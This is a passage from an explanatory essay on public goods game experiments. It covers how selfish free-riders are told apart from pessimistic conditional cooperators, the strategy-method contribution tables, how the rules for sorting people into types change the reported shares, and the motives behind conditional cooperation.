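# Conditional cooperation and free-riding in public goods games: selfish preferences or low expectations of others

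## The public goods game and two explanations of a zero contribution

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including people who did nothing to provide it. Clean air and donation-funded radio are examples. Each person therefore has a reason to let others pay, and economists call anyone who does so for that reason a free rider. The public goods game is a laboratory version of this problem. Each member of a small group receives some money or tokens and privately decides how much to keep and how much to put in a common project, which then pays every member equally, whatever each put in. Social scientists have run these games since the 1970s to find out when people will cooperate at their own expense.

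Most participants give something, and some give nothing. A person may give nothing because she is selfish, or because she expects the others to give nothing, even though she would gladly contribute if they did. The two kinds of people can look alike within a single round, but they would act quite differently if they knew the others were generous.

### The payoffs

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used a version with four players who start with 20 tokens each. A player's payoff is

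own payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (total contributed by all four).

The total includes the player's own contribution, so a token in the project returns 0.4 to its contributor, which is the marginal per capita return. The token also returns 0.4 to each of the other three members, so the group receives 1.6 in total. If every player either gives all 20 tokens or keeps them all, the payoffs are as follows.

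| Players who give all 20 | Project total | Payoff of each giver | Payoff of each keeper | Sum for the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 80 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 60 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Each player earns 32 tokens if all four give and 20 if nobody does. If one player keeps all her tokens while the other three give, the project holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player, so she earns 20 + 24 = 44. She gains 12 by not giving, and each of the others loses 8.

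That gain of 12 does not depend on what the others contribute. If the other three contribute S in total and the player contributes g, her payoff is 20 − g + 0.4(g + S), which simplifies to 20 + 0.4S − 0.6g. All four choose at the same time, so she cannot change S, and each token she contributes lowers her payoff by 0.6. Her own payoff is therefore highest at g = 0, whatever S is. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy.

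*Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter, 2007) describes the general form of the game, in which the experimenter multiplies the group's contributions by a number a and divides the result equally among n players. The dilemma exists when a is greater than 1 and a/n is less than 1 (here a is 1.6 and a/n is 0.4). If a were below 1, contributing would reduce the group's total earnings and nobody should want it, while if a/n were above 1, even a selfish player would contribute.

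If a player cares only about her own money, her expectations of what others will contribute cannot change her best choice. Low expectations therefore explain a zero contribution only in a player who would have given more had she expected others to give more, and such a player is not simply maximising her own money.

### One round, fixed groups and rematched groups

In a one-shot game the group plays only once, so nobody can reward or retaliate against the others afterwards. In many experiments the group instead plays repeatedly, often for ten rounds, and learns its total after each one. If all players want only money, know this about each other and know which round is the last, repetition makes no difference in theory. Nobody has a reason to contribute in round ten, so contributing in round nine cannot encourage others to contribute later, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

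But this conclusion holds only if everyone is certain that everyone else is selfish and rational. Suppose a selfish player thinks her group-mates might give more if she does. Giving 20 tokens in the first round costs her 12. If that leads each of the other three to give 10 tokens more in the next round than they otherwise would, she gets back 0.4 × 30 = 12, and any larger increase earns her a profit. She can keep giving for a while and stop near the end. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, called this the strategies hypothesis, building on an argument that David Kreps and his co-authors made about the prisoner's dilemma, a similar game for two players. Early contributions in a fixed group are therefore poor evidence of goodwill.

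Andreoni addressed this by regrouping participants. In each session, 20 participants, the "Strangers", played ten rounds in groups of five, which a computer reshuffled after every round. Fifteen others, the "Partners", stayed in the same groups throughout. When a Stranger sets a good example, most of the people who see it will be in other groups in the next round, so the benefit goes to someone else. Rematching also weakens retaliation, since a Stranger who withholds tokens in anger at her last group lowers the earnings of her next one instead.

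The separation is not perfect. Fischbacher and Gächter also reshuffled their groups each round, and calculated that a player had a 72 percent chance of meeting a given other player again during the remaining nine rounds, but only a 2.58 percent chance of meeting the same foursome. Play was anonymous, so nobody could recognise an old group-mate. Strategic motives are therefore weak, but players can still learn about the population. A Stranger who has just been in a group that contributed little may well expect less from the next one.

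If strategy were the main reason for giving, Partners should give more than Strangers. In Andreoni's experiment Strangers gave more, an average of 20.7 of their 50 tokens over the ten rounds, compared with 16.6 for Partners. Later comparisons have been mixed. Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, counted four results in which Strangers gave more, five in which Partners did and four with no difference. They still advised experimenters to use Strangers when testing a prediction about one-shot play. That seems right, because the results don't show how much strategy contributes to giving in fixed groups, and rematching at least makes strategy an unlikely explanation for what a particular player does.

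### What happens when people play

Ledyard's survey *Public Goods* (1993), which became the standard account of the early experiments, begins with an even simpler game. Four students receive $5 each and put any part of it in an envelope, and the experimenter doubles the total and splits it equally. Each student makes the most money by contributing nothing, but the group makes the most if everyone contributes the full $5, for a total of $20. Contributions typically total $8 to $12, or 40 to 60 percent of the group's optimum, with some people giving nothing, some giving everything and others falling in between.

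Contributions usually fall when the game is repeated. In one early experiment that Ledyard describes, Mark Isaac, Kenneth McCue and Charles Plott had groups of ten people play the game, most of them for several rounds. The first round produced about half of the highest possible group payoff, and the fifth produced 9 percent. How far contributions fall depends on the terms of the game. When Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas set the marginal per capita return at 0.3, average contributions fell from 43 percent of tokens in the first round to 17 percent in the tenth. At 0.75, they fell only from 60 to 57 percent. Later experiments with groups of 40 and 100 found no effect of repetition. Ledyard nonetheless called the decay "indisputable" where giving nothing is the dominant strategy. The exceptions he lists suggest a slightly weaker claim, that contributions normally fall in small groups when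 the marginal per capita return is low.

Substantial early giving rules out the idea that everybody is selfish and understands the game from the start. The later decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are generous regardless of what others do, because such people would have no obvious reason to stop. Much of the research since Ledyard has therefore looked at people whose generosity depends on how others behave. *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2010) surveys this work and reports that many participants are conditional cooperators, whose contributions rise with what they believe the group will give on average. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) uses data from 237 games to defend a rival account, in which people begin confused about the payoffs and gradually learn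 that giving loses money.

### Two players who give nothing

Suppose two people, Nora and Miles, play a one-shot game with the payoffs above, and both understand it perfectly. Nora would never contribute. If the others gave 20 tokens each, she would keep hers and earn 44. Miles would match the others' average contribution, so if they gave 20 each, he would also give 20 and earn 32 instead of 44. In this game, however, he expects them to give nothing, so he contributes zero, as Nora does.

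The experimenter directly sees a player's *choice*, which is the number of tokens she contributes, but not her belief or preference. Her *belief*, or expectation, is what she thinks the others will contribute on average. Her *preference* is what she wants from the situation. A contribution schedule can represent that preference here by listing what she would contribute at each possible average contribution of the others. Fischbacher and Gächter make the same simplification, arguing that they need to know only a person's best response to others, not how she ranks every possible outcome.

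A player with schedule f and belief b contributes g = f(b). Nora's schedule is f(b) = 0 for every b. Miles's is f(b) = b, which is simpler than the schedules of most real conditional cooperators, many of whom match others only in part. Both schedules give zero at b = 0. An observer who sees only g must infer both f and b from one number.

Nora is a selfish free-rider, someone who contributes nothing whatever others contribute. Miles's behavior is expectation-dependent defection, which means he contributes nothing because he expects the others to contribute nothing, but would contribute if they did. Gächter writes that a free rider who expects zero is "observationally equivalent" to a pessimistic conditional cooperator.

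His version of the problem can remain even when the experimenter asks people what they expect. If Nora says that she expects 12 tokens from the others and then gives nothing, she cannot be following a rule of matching what others give. But she may well say that she expects zero. Gächter notes that people may project their own tendencies onto others, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, and a person who would never give might easily suppose that nobody else would. Then Nora and Miles report the same belief and make the same choice, and they differ only in what they *would* do if they expected something else.

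That difference can greatly affect what a group earns. Four people like Nora earn 20 each, whatever anyone tells them beforehand. Four people like Miles also earn 20 each if all of them expect nothing from the others. With the same preferences, if all of them expect 20 tokens from the others, they contribute everything and earn 32 each.

### Whether the low expectation is correct

Miles is pessimistic in the sense that he expects the others to give little, whether or not he is right. If the other three give nothing, his belief is accurate, and knowing this beforehand would not have changed his contribution. If they give 10 tokens each, his belief is mistaken, and he would have contributed 10 had he known. His preference is the same in both cases, so whether he is selfish does not depend on whether his belief is accurate. Accurate information is enough to change what he does if he is mistaken,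 but if he is right, somebody else has to give first.

Andreoni's figures suggest that people who give nothing because they expect others to give little are probably mistaken in early rounds but probably right in late ones. In the first round, 15 percent of his Strangers gave nothing, while the average contribution was 25.4 of 50 tokens. Any of those zero contributors who had expected others to give close to nothing were badly wrong. By the tenth round, 70 percent of the Partners gave nothing, the average Partner gave 5.8 tokens, and two of the six fixed groups had reached zero altogether. A Partner who expected next to nothing at that stage was usually close to the truth. These figures are for contributions, not expectations, so they cannot show how many of the zeros came from pessimism, whether mistaken or accurate.

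Accurate expectations can also mislead people about each other's motives. In the group of four people like Miles who all expect nothing, each correctly predicts that the others will contribute nothing, but would be wrong to infer that they are selfish. Their low expectations cause the zero contributions, and if the experimenter announces the group's total of zero after the round, everyone sees that their prediction was correct. Mistaken pessimism is easier to correct by repeating the game. If Miles gives nothing and then learns that his group contributed 30 tokens, he can work out that the other three gave 10 on average.

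The evidence on people's expectations gives little support to mistaken pessimism as a general explanation of zero contributions. Fischbacher and Gächter asked their 140 participants in every round what they expected their group-mates to contribute, and paid them a little for accurate answers. Average beliefs and average contributions both fell in all six sessions, but the average belief was higher than the average contribution in almost every round, so the typical error was optimism. These averages could still hide a minority who expected too little. *Belief heterogeneity and contributions decay among conditional cooperators in public goods games* (Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and Smith, 2017) reports that conditional cooperators differ considerably in their initial expectations, with some optimistic and others pessimistic.

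## Measuring how contributions depend on what others give

An experimenter who watches Nora and Miles play one round sees both give nothing. To tell them apart, she would need to know how much each would give if the others gave an average of 5, 12 or 20 tokens, but in one round she can observe only one of these responses from each player. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, solved this problem by asking participants in advance how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, and paying them according to their answers. Their design has since become the most common way to measure conditional cooperation.

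### Two decisions and a die

The experiment used the game described above. After reading the instructions, all participants correctly answered ten control questions about the payoffs. Each then made two decisions, with no time limit and without knowing what anyone else had chosen.

The first was the *unconditional contribution*, the ordinary decision about how many of the 20 tokens to put in the project. The second was a *contribution table* with 21 rows, one for each average amount the other three members might contribute, from 0 to 20 tokens, rounded to a whole number. In each row, the participant entered how much she would contribute in that case. Economists call this the strategy method, in which a player commits to a response to every possible action of the others before she learns what they did. The participant's 21 entries make up her contribution schedule.

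After everyone had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die to pick the member of each group whose table would count. The other three members contributed their unconditional amounts, and the chosen member contributed the amount she had entered in her table for their average. Each person therefore had a one in four chance of contributing according to her table and a three in four chance of contributing her unconditional amount, so she had a financial reason to take both decisions seriously.

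Fischbacher and colleagues explained the procedure to participants with examples like this one. Four members make unconditional contributions of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, and a die roll selects the fourth member to contribute according to her table. The other three contribute an average of 6 tokens. In her table, she entered 5 for an average of 6, so she contributes 5 tokens instead of her unconditional 10. The project then holds 4 + 6 + 8 + 5 = 23 tokens and pays each member 0.4 × 23 = 9.2.

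| Member | Unconditional contribution | Contribution that counts | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 | 4 | 25.2 |
| Second | 6 | 6 | 23.2 |
| Third | 8 | 8 | 21.2 |
| Fourth (table counts) | 10 | 5 | 24.2 |

If the fourth member had entered 0 beside 6, the project would have held 18 tokens and she would have earned 20 + 7.2 = 27.2. Her entry of 5 therefore cost her 3 tokens, which participants could exchange for real money, so it is better evidence of what she is willing to do than a survey answer that didn't affect her earnings.

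### Why beliefs drop out of the table

The fourth member's unconditional contribution of 10 is hard to interpret. She may match others exactly and expect them to give 10, or she may give half of what others give and expect them to give 20.

When she fills in the table, she doesn't have to guess what the others will give. The entry beside 6 takes effect only if the others average 6 tokens. Even if she thinks this very unlikely, she has no reason to write a different number. In the notation used earlier, her unconditional contribution is f(b), where b is a single belief that the experimenter doesn't know. The table lists f(0), f(1) and so on up to f(20).

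Nora would enter 21 zeros, and Miles would copy the others' average in every row. Their tables match only in the first row and differ by 20 tokens in the last.

A player who cares only about her own money should enter zero in every row, because each token she contributes costs her 0.6 whatever the others give. She also cannot profit from appearing cooperative, because the game lasts one round and the member whose table counts in effect moves last, so nobody can respond to her. Fischbacher and colleagues therefore treat a rising schedule as an unambiguous measure of willingness to cooperate conditionally. That conclusion holds only if participants understand the payoffs, which is disputed.

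A selfish player might still contribute in the unconditional decision to raise the average that determines the fourth member's response. Fischbacher and colleagues mention this possibility, but the player would usually lose money. If the fourth member matches the others' average exactly, an extra token from one of them raises the average by a third of a token and her contribution by about the same amount. The player who gave the extra token gets back 0.4 + 0.4/3, or about 0.53 tokens. He would profit only if she added more than 4.5 tokens for every one-token rise in the average.

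The table also doesn't show how the others' contributions are distributed. An average of 6 could mean that all three others gave 6, or that one gave 18 and two gave nothing. Someone who wants to reward the generous member but not the other two has to choose a single number for both situations. The method also assumes that people would do what they wrote if they actually faced the situation. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) cites two earlier papers to support the view that the strategy method predicts behavior well once the experimenter knows a person's beliefs.

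### The 44 participants in Zurich

The participants were 44 first-year students at the University of Zurich, from various fields other than economics. They earned about $21 on average. Fischbacher and colleagues sorted the participants' schedules as follows.

| Type | Contribution schedule | People | Mean unconditional contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperator | Rises with the others' average | 22 (50%) | 8.4 |
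| Selfish free-rider | Zero in all 21 rows | 13 (30%) | 2.0 |
| Hump-shaped | Rises, then falls | 6 (14%) | 9.0 |
| Other | One constant, two without a clear pattern | 3 (7%) | 12.7 |

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched others exactly, as Miles does. Sixteen, including these four, had schedules that rose without ever falling, and another five had schedules that rose overall with a few dips. (Fischbacher and colleagues don't account for the remaining person.) When conditional cooperators didn't match exactly, they mostly gave less, which Fischbacher and colleagues call a "self-serving bias". Only 11.9 percent of their entries, or about 55 out of 462, were higher than the average they were responding to. The usual form was therefore imperfect conditional cooperation, in which people give more when others do, but less than the others give.

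The six people with hump-shaped schedules nearly matched the others' average contribution up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as that average rose further. They are hard to classify as either selfish or cooperative. If the others gave 20 each, such a person might contribute very little, and an observer who saw only that choice could mistake her for Nora.

Pessimism cannot explain the tables of the 13 free-riders, because each of them entered zero even where the table specified that everyone else had contributed all 20 tokens. Yet their unconditional contributions averaged 2.0 tokens, so at least one of them gave something in that decision. Fischbacher and colleagues rightly regard the two sets of choices as largely consistent, but the exception matters for interpreting individuals. A selfish player had little to gain by contributing unconditionally, as the calculation above shows. The unconditional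 decision came first, so whoever contributed may have thought differently about the problem once the table appeared, or may have misjudged the payoffs.

### Larger and more varied samples

Forty-four students are too few to show precisely how common each type is. Thirteen were free-riders, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for their share of about 18 to 44 percent. The interval for conditional cooperators is about 36 to 64 percent.

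Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation: Review and refinement*, collected data from 17 replications, with more than 7,000 participants in all. Conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern, free-riding was frequent, and very few people unconditionally gave more than a minimal amount. This matched the original ranking of the types. Different studies had used different criteria for the types, so Thöni and Volk refined the definitions to settle the ambiguous cases.

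In *Measuring Conditional Cooperation*, Herrmann and Thöni (2007) report an early replication in Russia with 160 students from four urban and rural locations. According to the published version, the mix of types was very similar across the four locations. The share of conditional cooperators was comparable to that in Switzerland, but the shares of the other types differed. The study therefore supports the finding that conditional cooperators are common, but it gives less reason to treat 30 percent as a general figure for free-riders.

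American samples have produced much higher shares of conditional cooperators. Kocher and colleagues found 80.6 percent in the United States in *Conditional cooperation on three continents* (2008), as reported in *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games* (Eichenseer and Moser, 2019). Eichenseer and Moser found 79.3 percent among 232 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Only 13.8 percent of these workers were free-riders.

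A study of twins, *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, found lower shares of 43.6 percent conditional cooperators and 24.8 percent free-riders. On average, participants gave 1.0 token when the others gave nothing, 6.2 when the others gave 10, and 10.0 when the others gave 20, so the average response was about half of what others gave. The standard deviation rose from 3.4 tokens when the others gave nothing to 9.1 when they gave 20. Because contributions had to be between 0 and 20, the standard deviation could not be much more than 10, and it would get that high only if about half the people gave everything and the rest gave nothing. Many people must therefore have been close to one extreme or the other when the others gave 20. When the others gave nothing, most people gave little or nothing, so choices in that case are a poor way to tell people apart.

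All of these samples consist of students, twins or online workers. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) analysed data that the OECD collected from 7,236 adults in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States, in samples representative by age, gender and income. Participants had 10 units of money and filled in a table with 11 rows, and the marginal per capita return was again 0.4. Kovacs and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's schedule. The line sloped upwards for 82 percent of people, was flat for 15 percent and sloped downwards for 3 percent.

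The 82 percent is not directly comparable with the 50 percent in Zurich, because it counts any schedule that slopes upward, however slightly, and even a hump-shaped one if it ends higher than it begins. At most about 15 percent of these adults were selfish free-riders in the strict sense, since anyone who enters zero in every row is among the 15 percent with flat schedules. The true share is probably lower, because the flat group also includes anyone who always gives the same positive amount.

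People with similar schedules can also contribute quite different amounts. Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, ran one-shot games in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) People contributed more in the United States and the United Kingdom, but cooperative preferences were similar in all four countries, and differences in beliefs explained most of the gap. Someone who saw only the contributions might well have concluded that the Moroccan and Turkish participants were more selfish.

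### How the sorting rule changes the shares

Part of the variation between studies comes from how researchers sort schedules into types. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, describe earlier data in which 551 participants produced 397 different schedules. Only two schedules were at all common, zero in every row and exact matching. Of the other 395, 381 came from one person each. A researcher who wants four or five types has to decide which schedules to group together.

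The 2001 rule defines free-riders strictly and conditional cooperators loosely. Free-riders must enter zero in all 21 rows, while conditional cooperators only need entries that have a positive and statistically significant Spearman correlation with the others' average contribution. The Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it measures how consistently the entries rise, not how much.

A participant might give nothing when the others average 10 tokens or less, and one token when they average 11 or more. Her Spearman correlation would be about 0.87, which is highly significant with 21 rows. The rule would therefore classify her as a conditional cooperator, along with people who would contribute all 20 tokens if the others did. But she keeps at least 19 tokens in every row, so replacing her with Nora would make little difference to her group.

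Several researchers have loosened the definition of a free-rider to include people like her. *No association between genetic variants in MAOA, OXTR, and AVPR1a* counts anyone as a free-rider if their highest entry is 4 tokens or less, which is 20 percent of the endowment. In their study of forest groups in Ethiopia, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) still counted people as free-riders if they gave one token out of 20, according to *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game*. They counted people as altruists only if they gave the maximum in every row.

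The data in that last paper, from an online survey of 265 people in Hungary, show how much these choices matter. The paper first applies the 2001 rule and then its own, which calls people "cooperators" only if they give at least as much as the others. The figures below all come from the same schedules.

| Who counts as a free-rider | Share | Who counts as a conditional cooperator | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
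| Gives zero in every row | 6.8% | Entries rise significantly with the others' average | 80.4% |
| Always gives less than 25% of the endowment | 10.6% | Matches or exceeds the others' average in every row | 59.2% |
| Either of these, or never gives more than the others | 24.2% | The same | 59.2% |

The survey didn't pay its respondents, and only 138 of them answered both questions about the payoffs correctly, so the percentages are a doubtful guide to behavior with real money. The comparison between rules doesn't depend on how well they predict that behavior, because the same answers yield a free-rider share of 7 percent or 24 percent, depending on the definition.

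The paper's "conditional free riders", who make up 13.6 percent of the respondents, are mainly people who contribute more when others do but don't fully keep up. The name makes some sense, since they take advantage of more generous members, but it groups them with people who never respond to what others give. Someone who gives half of what others give will contribute 10 tokens if the others give 20 and nothing if they give nothing. If she gives nothing, low expectations of others may well be the reason, as they are for Miles.

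Fallucchi and colleagues instead use cluster analysis, which groups similar schedules together. Drawing on six earlier studies, they distinguish people who give almost nothing, those who give about half of what others give, those who match others almost one for one (strong conditional cooperators), those who always give nearly everything, and those who give about half their endowment regardless of what others give. Strong conditional cooperators made up 38.8 percent of participants in the earlier studies and about a quarter in the new experiment by Fallucchi and colleagues. The researchers also varied the payoffs in that experiment to find out why people match others.

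Eichenseer and Moser applied both kinds of rule to the same 232 people. Under Thöni and Volk's definitions, 32 were free-riders and 184 were conditional cooperators. Clustering classed 43 people as selfish and most of the others as weak (90) or strong (93) conditional cooperators. So many of the 79 percent who count as conditional cooperators under the first method match others only in part. *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* makes a similar distinction with its own statistical model, which sorted 372 participants into 171 cooperators, 107 "tempted cooperators" and 94 people who played selfishly.

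Which of these rules is best depends on what it is used for. Requiring a zero in every row gives the clearest evidence that a person's zeros don't depend on her expectations, and it should wrongly classify few people as selfish. But it will miss people who are effectively selfish and enter a token in a few rows. To predict what a group will earn, it is more useful to know how much each person would give when others give a lot, which you can't tell from the label "conditional cooperator".

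### Whether a schedule lasts

A schedule is most useful if it still describes how the person would behave a week later, or after ten disappointing rounds. If her schedule changes with experience, the one she filled in at the start cannot explain why she gives nothing at the end.

In a questionnaire after the experiment, Fischbacher and colleagues asked participants to fill in the table again, this time hypothetically, and got almost identical schedules. This shows that people weren't entering numbers at random. It is weak evidence of lasting preferences, though, because little time had passed, participants could remember their answers, and nobody had played repeated rounds with free-riders in between.

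Studies over longer periods partly disagree about whether types are stable. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* cites Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012) and Gächter and colleagues (2022) for the claim that they are. It also cites a dissenting paper by Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), *The stability of conditional cooperation*, whose subtitle states that beliefs alone cannot explain the decline of cooperation. If that is right, at least some people who stop contributing have changed their contribution schedules as well as their expectations.

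Another test is whether contribution schedules predict behavior in a different game. Kovacs and colleagues also had their participants play a trust game, in which one person sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to return. People with steeper schedules tended to return more, particularly when they had received little. But the amount people gave away in a simple sharing task, where the recipient could do nothing in return, predicted what they returned better than their schedules did. The schedule evidently measures a tendency that carries over to other situations, though general generosity accounts for more of what people return in the trust game.

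Eichenseer and Moser compared the contribution table with a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each player either sends her money or keeps it. Both earn 20 points if both send and 10 if both keep. If only one sends, she earns nothing and the other earns 30. Participants stated in advance how they would respond to each possible first move, so their answers form a contribution table with two rows. Someone who sends only if the first player sends is a conditional cooperator, and someone who keeps in both cases is selfish.

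Of the 134 people who cooperated conditionally in the prisoner's dilemma, 125 (93 percent) were also conditional cooperators in the public goods game under Thöni and Volk's definitions. Selfishness was less consistent across the two games. Of the 32 people who entered zero in every row of the table, 27 (84 percent) were also selfish in the prisoner's dilemma. But of the 78 people who were selfish in the prisoner's dilemma, only 27 (35 percent) had all-zero tables, and 44 were conditional cooperators in the public goods game.

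Eichenseer and Moser suggest that the longer table may confuse some selfish people into looking cooperative. Another explanation is that the prisoner's dilemma allows only full cooperation or none, so a person who would return half of what others give cannot do so. Some of the people who look selfish in that game may therefore be imperfect conditional cooperators who would have contributed something if they could. Their data fit this explanation fairly well, since about 80 percent of the strong conditional cooperators in the public goods game also cooperated conditionally in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 50 percent of the weak ones.

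## Motives that produce conditional cooperation

Miles's contribution table shows that he gives more when others do, but not why. He might dislike earning more than people who contributed, want to repay their kindness, or copy what others do. He might also have misunderstood the game. Any of these could explain the table, but they lead to different behavior when the payoffs change or when a computer sets the others' contributions.

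### Why altruism and warm glow predict a flat schedule

Generosity can explain why people give, but in this game it doesn't by itself explain why they give more when others do. Suppose a player values each token another member earns as much as w tokens of her own. If she contributes a token, she loses 0.6 and each of the other three gains 0.4, so her satisfaction changes by 1.2w − 0.6. She should contribute all 20 tokens if w is above 0.5 and none if it is below. This calculation doesn't depend on what the others contribute, so her schedule is flat.

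Economists use the term "warm glow" for the satisfaction people get from the act of giving, whatever it achieves. A player might enjoy giving her first few tokens most and stop at 8, because the ninth would give her less satisfaction than the 0.6 it costs. That cost is the same whatever the others do, so she would enter 8 in every row of the table. *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* (Katuščák and Miklánek, 2022) makes the same point about both theories. In its experiment, 9.4 percent of participants gave the same positive amount in every row, while 57.6 percent were conditional cooperators.

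### Inequality aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal payoffs, and dislike them more when they are the ones behind. If player i earns xᵢ in a group of n, her utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other players. The second term is her dislike of being behind, which α measures, and the third is her dislike of being ahead, which β measures. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. With only one other player, someone with a β of 0.5 who is ahead doesn't mind whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to him. At a β of 1 she would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead, which they consider implausible.

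Payoffs in the public goods game differ only by how much each person kept. Suppose the other three members all give the same amount, and a player gives one token less than they do. She gains 1 − a in money, where a is the marginal per capita return, but she ends up one token ahead of each of them, which lowers her utility by β. She matches them if β is greater than 1 − a. If β is less than 1 − a, she gives nothing whatever the others do, because giving a token never reduces her lead enough to make up for the money she loses. She never gives more than all the others, because she would both lose money and fall behind.

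When a is 0.4, β has to exceed 0.6. If all four members give 20 tokens, a player whose α and β are both 0.8 earns 32 and nobody is ahead. If she alone keeps her tokens, she earns 44 but is 20 ahead of everyone, so her utility is 44 − 0.8 × 20 = 28. This is less than 32, so she prefers to contribute.

Now suppose everyone knows that one of the other three, Nora, gives nothing. If our player and the remaining two each give 20, our player earns 24 and Nora earns 44, so our player's utility is 24 − 0.8 × 20/3, or about 18.7. If she gives nothing while those two still give 20, she earns 36, which is 20 more than each of those two. Her utility is then 36 − 0.8 × 40/3, or about 25.3, so she stops contributing.

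A different player might be more tolerant of Nora. If a contributor withholds a token, she gains 1 − a, reduces Nora's lead over her by one token and moves one token ahead of the two others. She keeps contributing only if

(2/3)β > (1 − a) + (1/3)α.

With a at 0.4, this means β must exceed 0.9 + α/2. Since α is at least as large as β, β would have to be above 1.8, which the model rules out, so nobody contributes. The same conclusion follows from Fehr and Schmidt's general result. If k players have a β below 1 − a, and k/(n − 1) is greater than a/2, the only equilibrium has everyone giving nothing. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Here k/(n − 1) is 1/3 and a/2 is 0.2, so the condition holds.

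At a return of 0.75, β has to exceed only 0.375 + α/2. A player with an α of 1 and a β of 0.9 barely meets this condition. Her utility is about 38.3 if she gives 20 alongside the two other contributors, and 38 if she gives nothing. Three such players can therefore keep contributing while Nora gives nothing. A second known free-rider would end their contributions, because free-riders would then be 2/3 of the other players each contributor faces, which is more than half the return (0.375).

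Everyone giving nothing is an equilibrium at both returns, even if all four players are very fair-minded, because a lone contributor would lose money and earn less than the others. The outcome for such players then depends on what they expect each other to give, as it does for four people like Miles.

In most experiments nobody knows who the free-riders are, and under this model even a small suspicion that others will free-ride can stop someone from contributing. Suppose the player whose α and β are both 0.8 thinks each of the others has an 85 percent chance of giving all 20 tokens and a 15 percent chance of giving none. She expects them to give 17 tokens each on average. But her expected benefit from each token she gives is 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is less than the 0.6 she loses by giving it, so she gives nothing. An observer who knew only her average belief and her contribution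 would probably call her selfish.

The model can also produce imperfect conditional cooperation. At a return of 0.4 in a group of four, an inequality-averse player never wants to give more than the lowest contributor. If she thinks an average of 10 in the contribution table probably includes someone who gave 4, she has a reason to enter less than 10. If she assumes the others all gave the same amount, the model predicts she either matches them exactly or gives nothing, which is not what most conditional cooperators do.

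Fehr and Schmidt collected final-round results from experiments with 1,042 participants and found that 73 percent gave nothing. Their model can explain this because most groups would include a free-rider. If 30 percent of people are free-riders, as in the Zurich experiment, only about 24 percent of random groups of four would have none. But selfish players would also give nothing in the last round, so this is weak evidence for inequality aversion. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment where participants could pay to reduce each other's earnings. Roughly 80 percent contributed everything in the final round, though most of the same people had given close to nothing without that option. If everyone were selfish, no one would pay to punish others in the last round, so players would have had no reason to fear punishment.

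### Reciprocity and conformity

Inequality-averse players care only about how much everyone ends up with, while reciprocators also care about what the others meant to do. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, as Fehr and Schmidt summarise it, people want to be nice to those who treat them fairly and to hurt those who hurt them, and they judge an action by the intention behind it. The model covers only two-player games, so it can't be applied directly to a public goods game with four players. Robert Sugden proposed a rule for larger groups in 1984. If everyone else gives at least a certain amount, and you would want everyone, including yourself, to give that much, you are obliged to give at least that much too.

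Conformity means following what other people do, regardless of the payoffs. People may conform because they think others' behavior shows what is socially appropriate, or because they are unsure what to do and think others may know better. A conformist would respond to what strangers in another group did, even though their choices don't affect her earnings.

Nicholas Bardsley and Rupert Sausgruber used this idea in a 2005 experiment in which participants saw contributions by members of their own group and of another group. When the other group's contributions changed and their own group's did not, any response had to come from conformity. Bardsley and Sausgruber attributed a third of the combined effect to conformity and two thirds to reciprocity. Katuščák and Miklánek argue that this understates conformity. The other members of a participant's own group had also seen the other group's contributions,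 so if they contributed differently, the participant might assume they had a good reason and follow them instead. The experiment also didn't separate reciprocity from inequality aversion.

Field evidence for conformity comes from a game in which Colombian fishermen chose how much to take from a shared resource. According to an earlier draft by Katuščák and Miklánek (2020), Velez, Stranlund and Murphy found that each fisherman chose to take more when the others did, and concluded that conformity best explained this.

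### Removing the motives one at a time

Katuščák and Miklánek tried to measure all of these motives in one experiment with 191 students in Prague. Each student had 10 tokens, and the marginal per capita return was set at 0.75 so that there would be many conditional cooperators to study. After an ordinary contribution decision, each student filled in four contribution tables in varying order. The payoffs were the same in every table, but the source of the other three members' contributions changed, and so did the meaning of the number the student was responding to.

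| Who sets the others' contributions | Number the student responds to | Motives that could matter | Average slope | Conditional cooperators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The other members | Their average | Reciprocity, conformity, inequality aversion, residual factors | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| Three people outside the group | The other members' average | Conformity, inequality aversion, residual factors | 0.492 | 56.0% |
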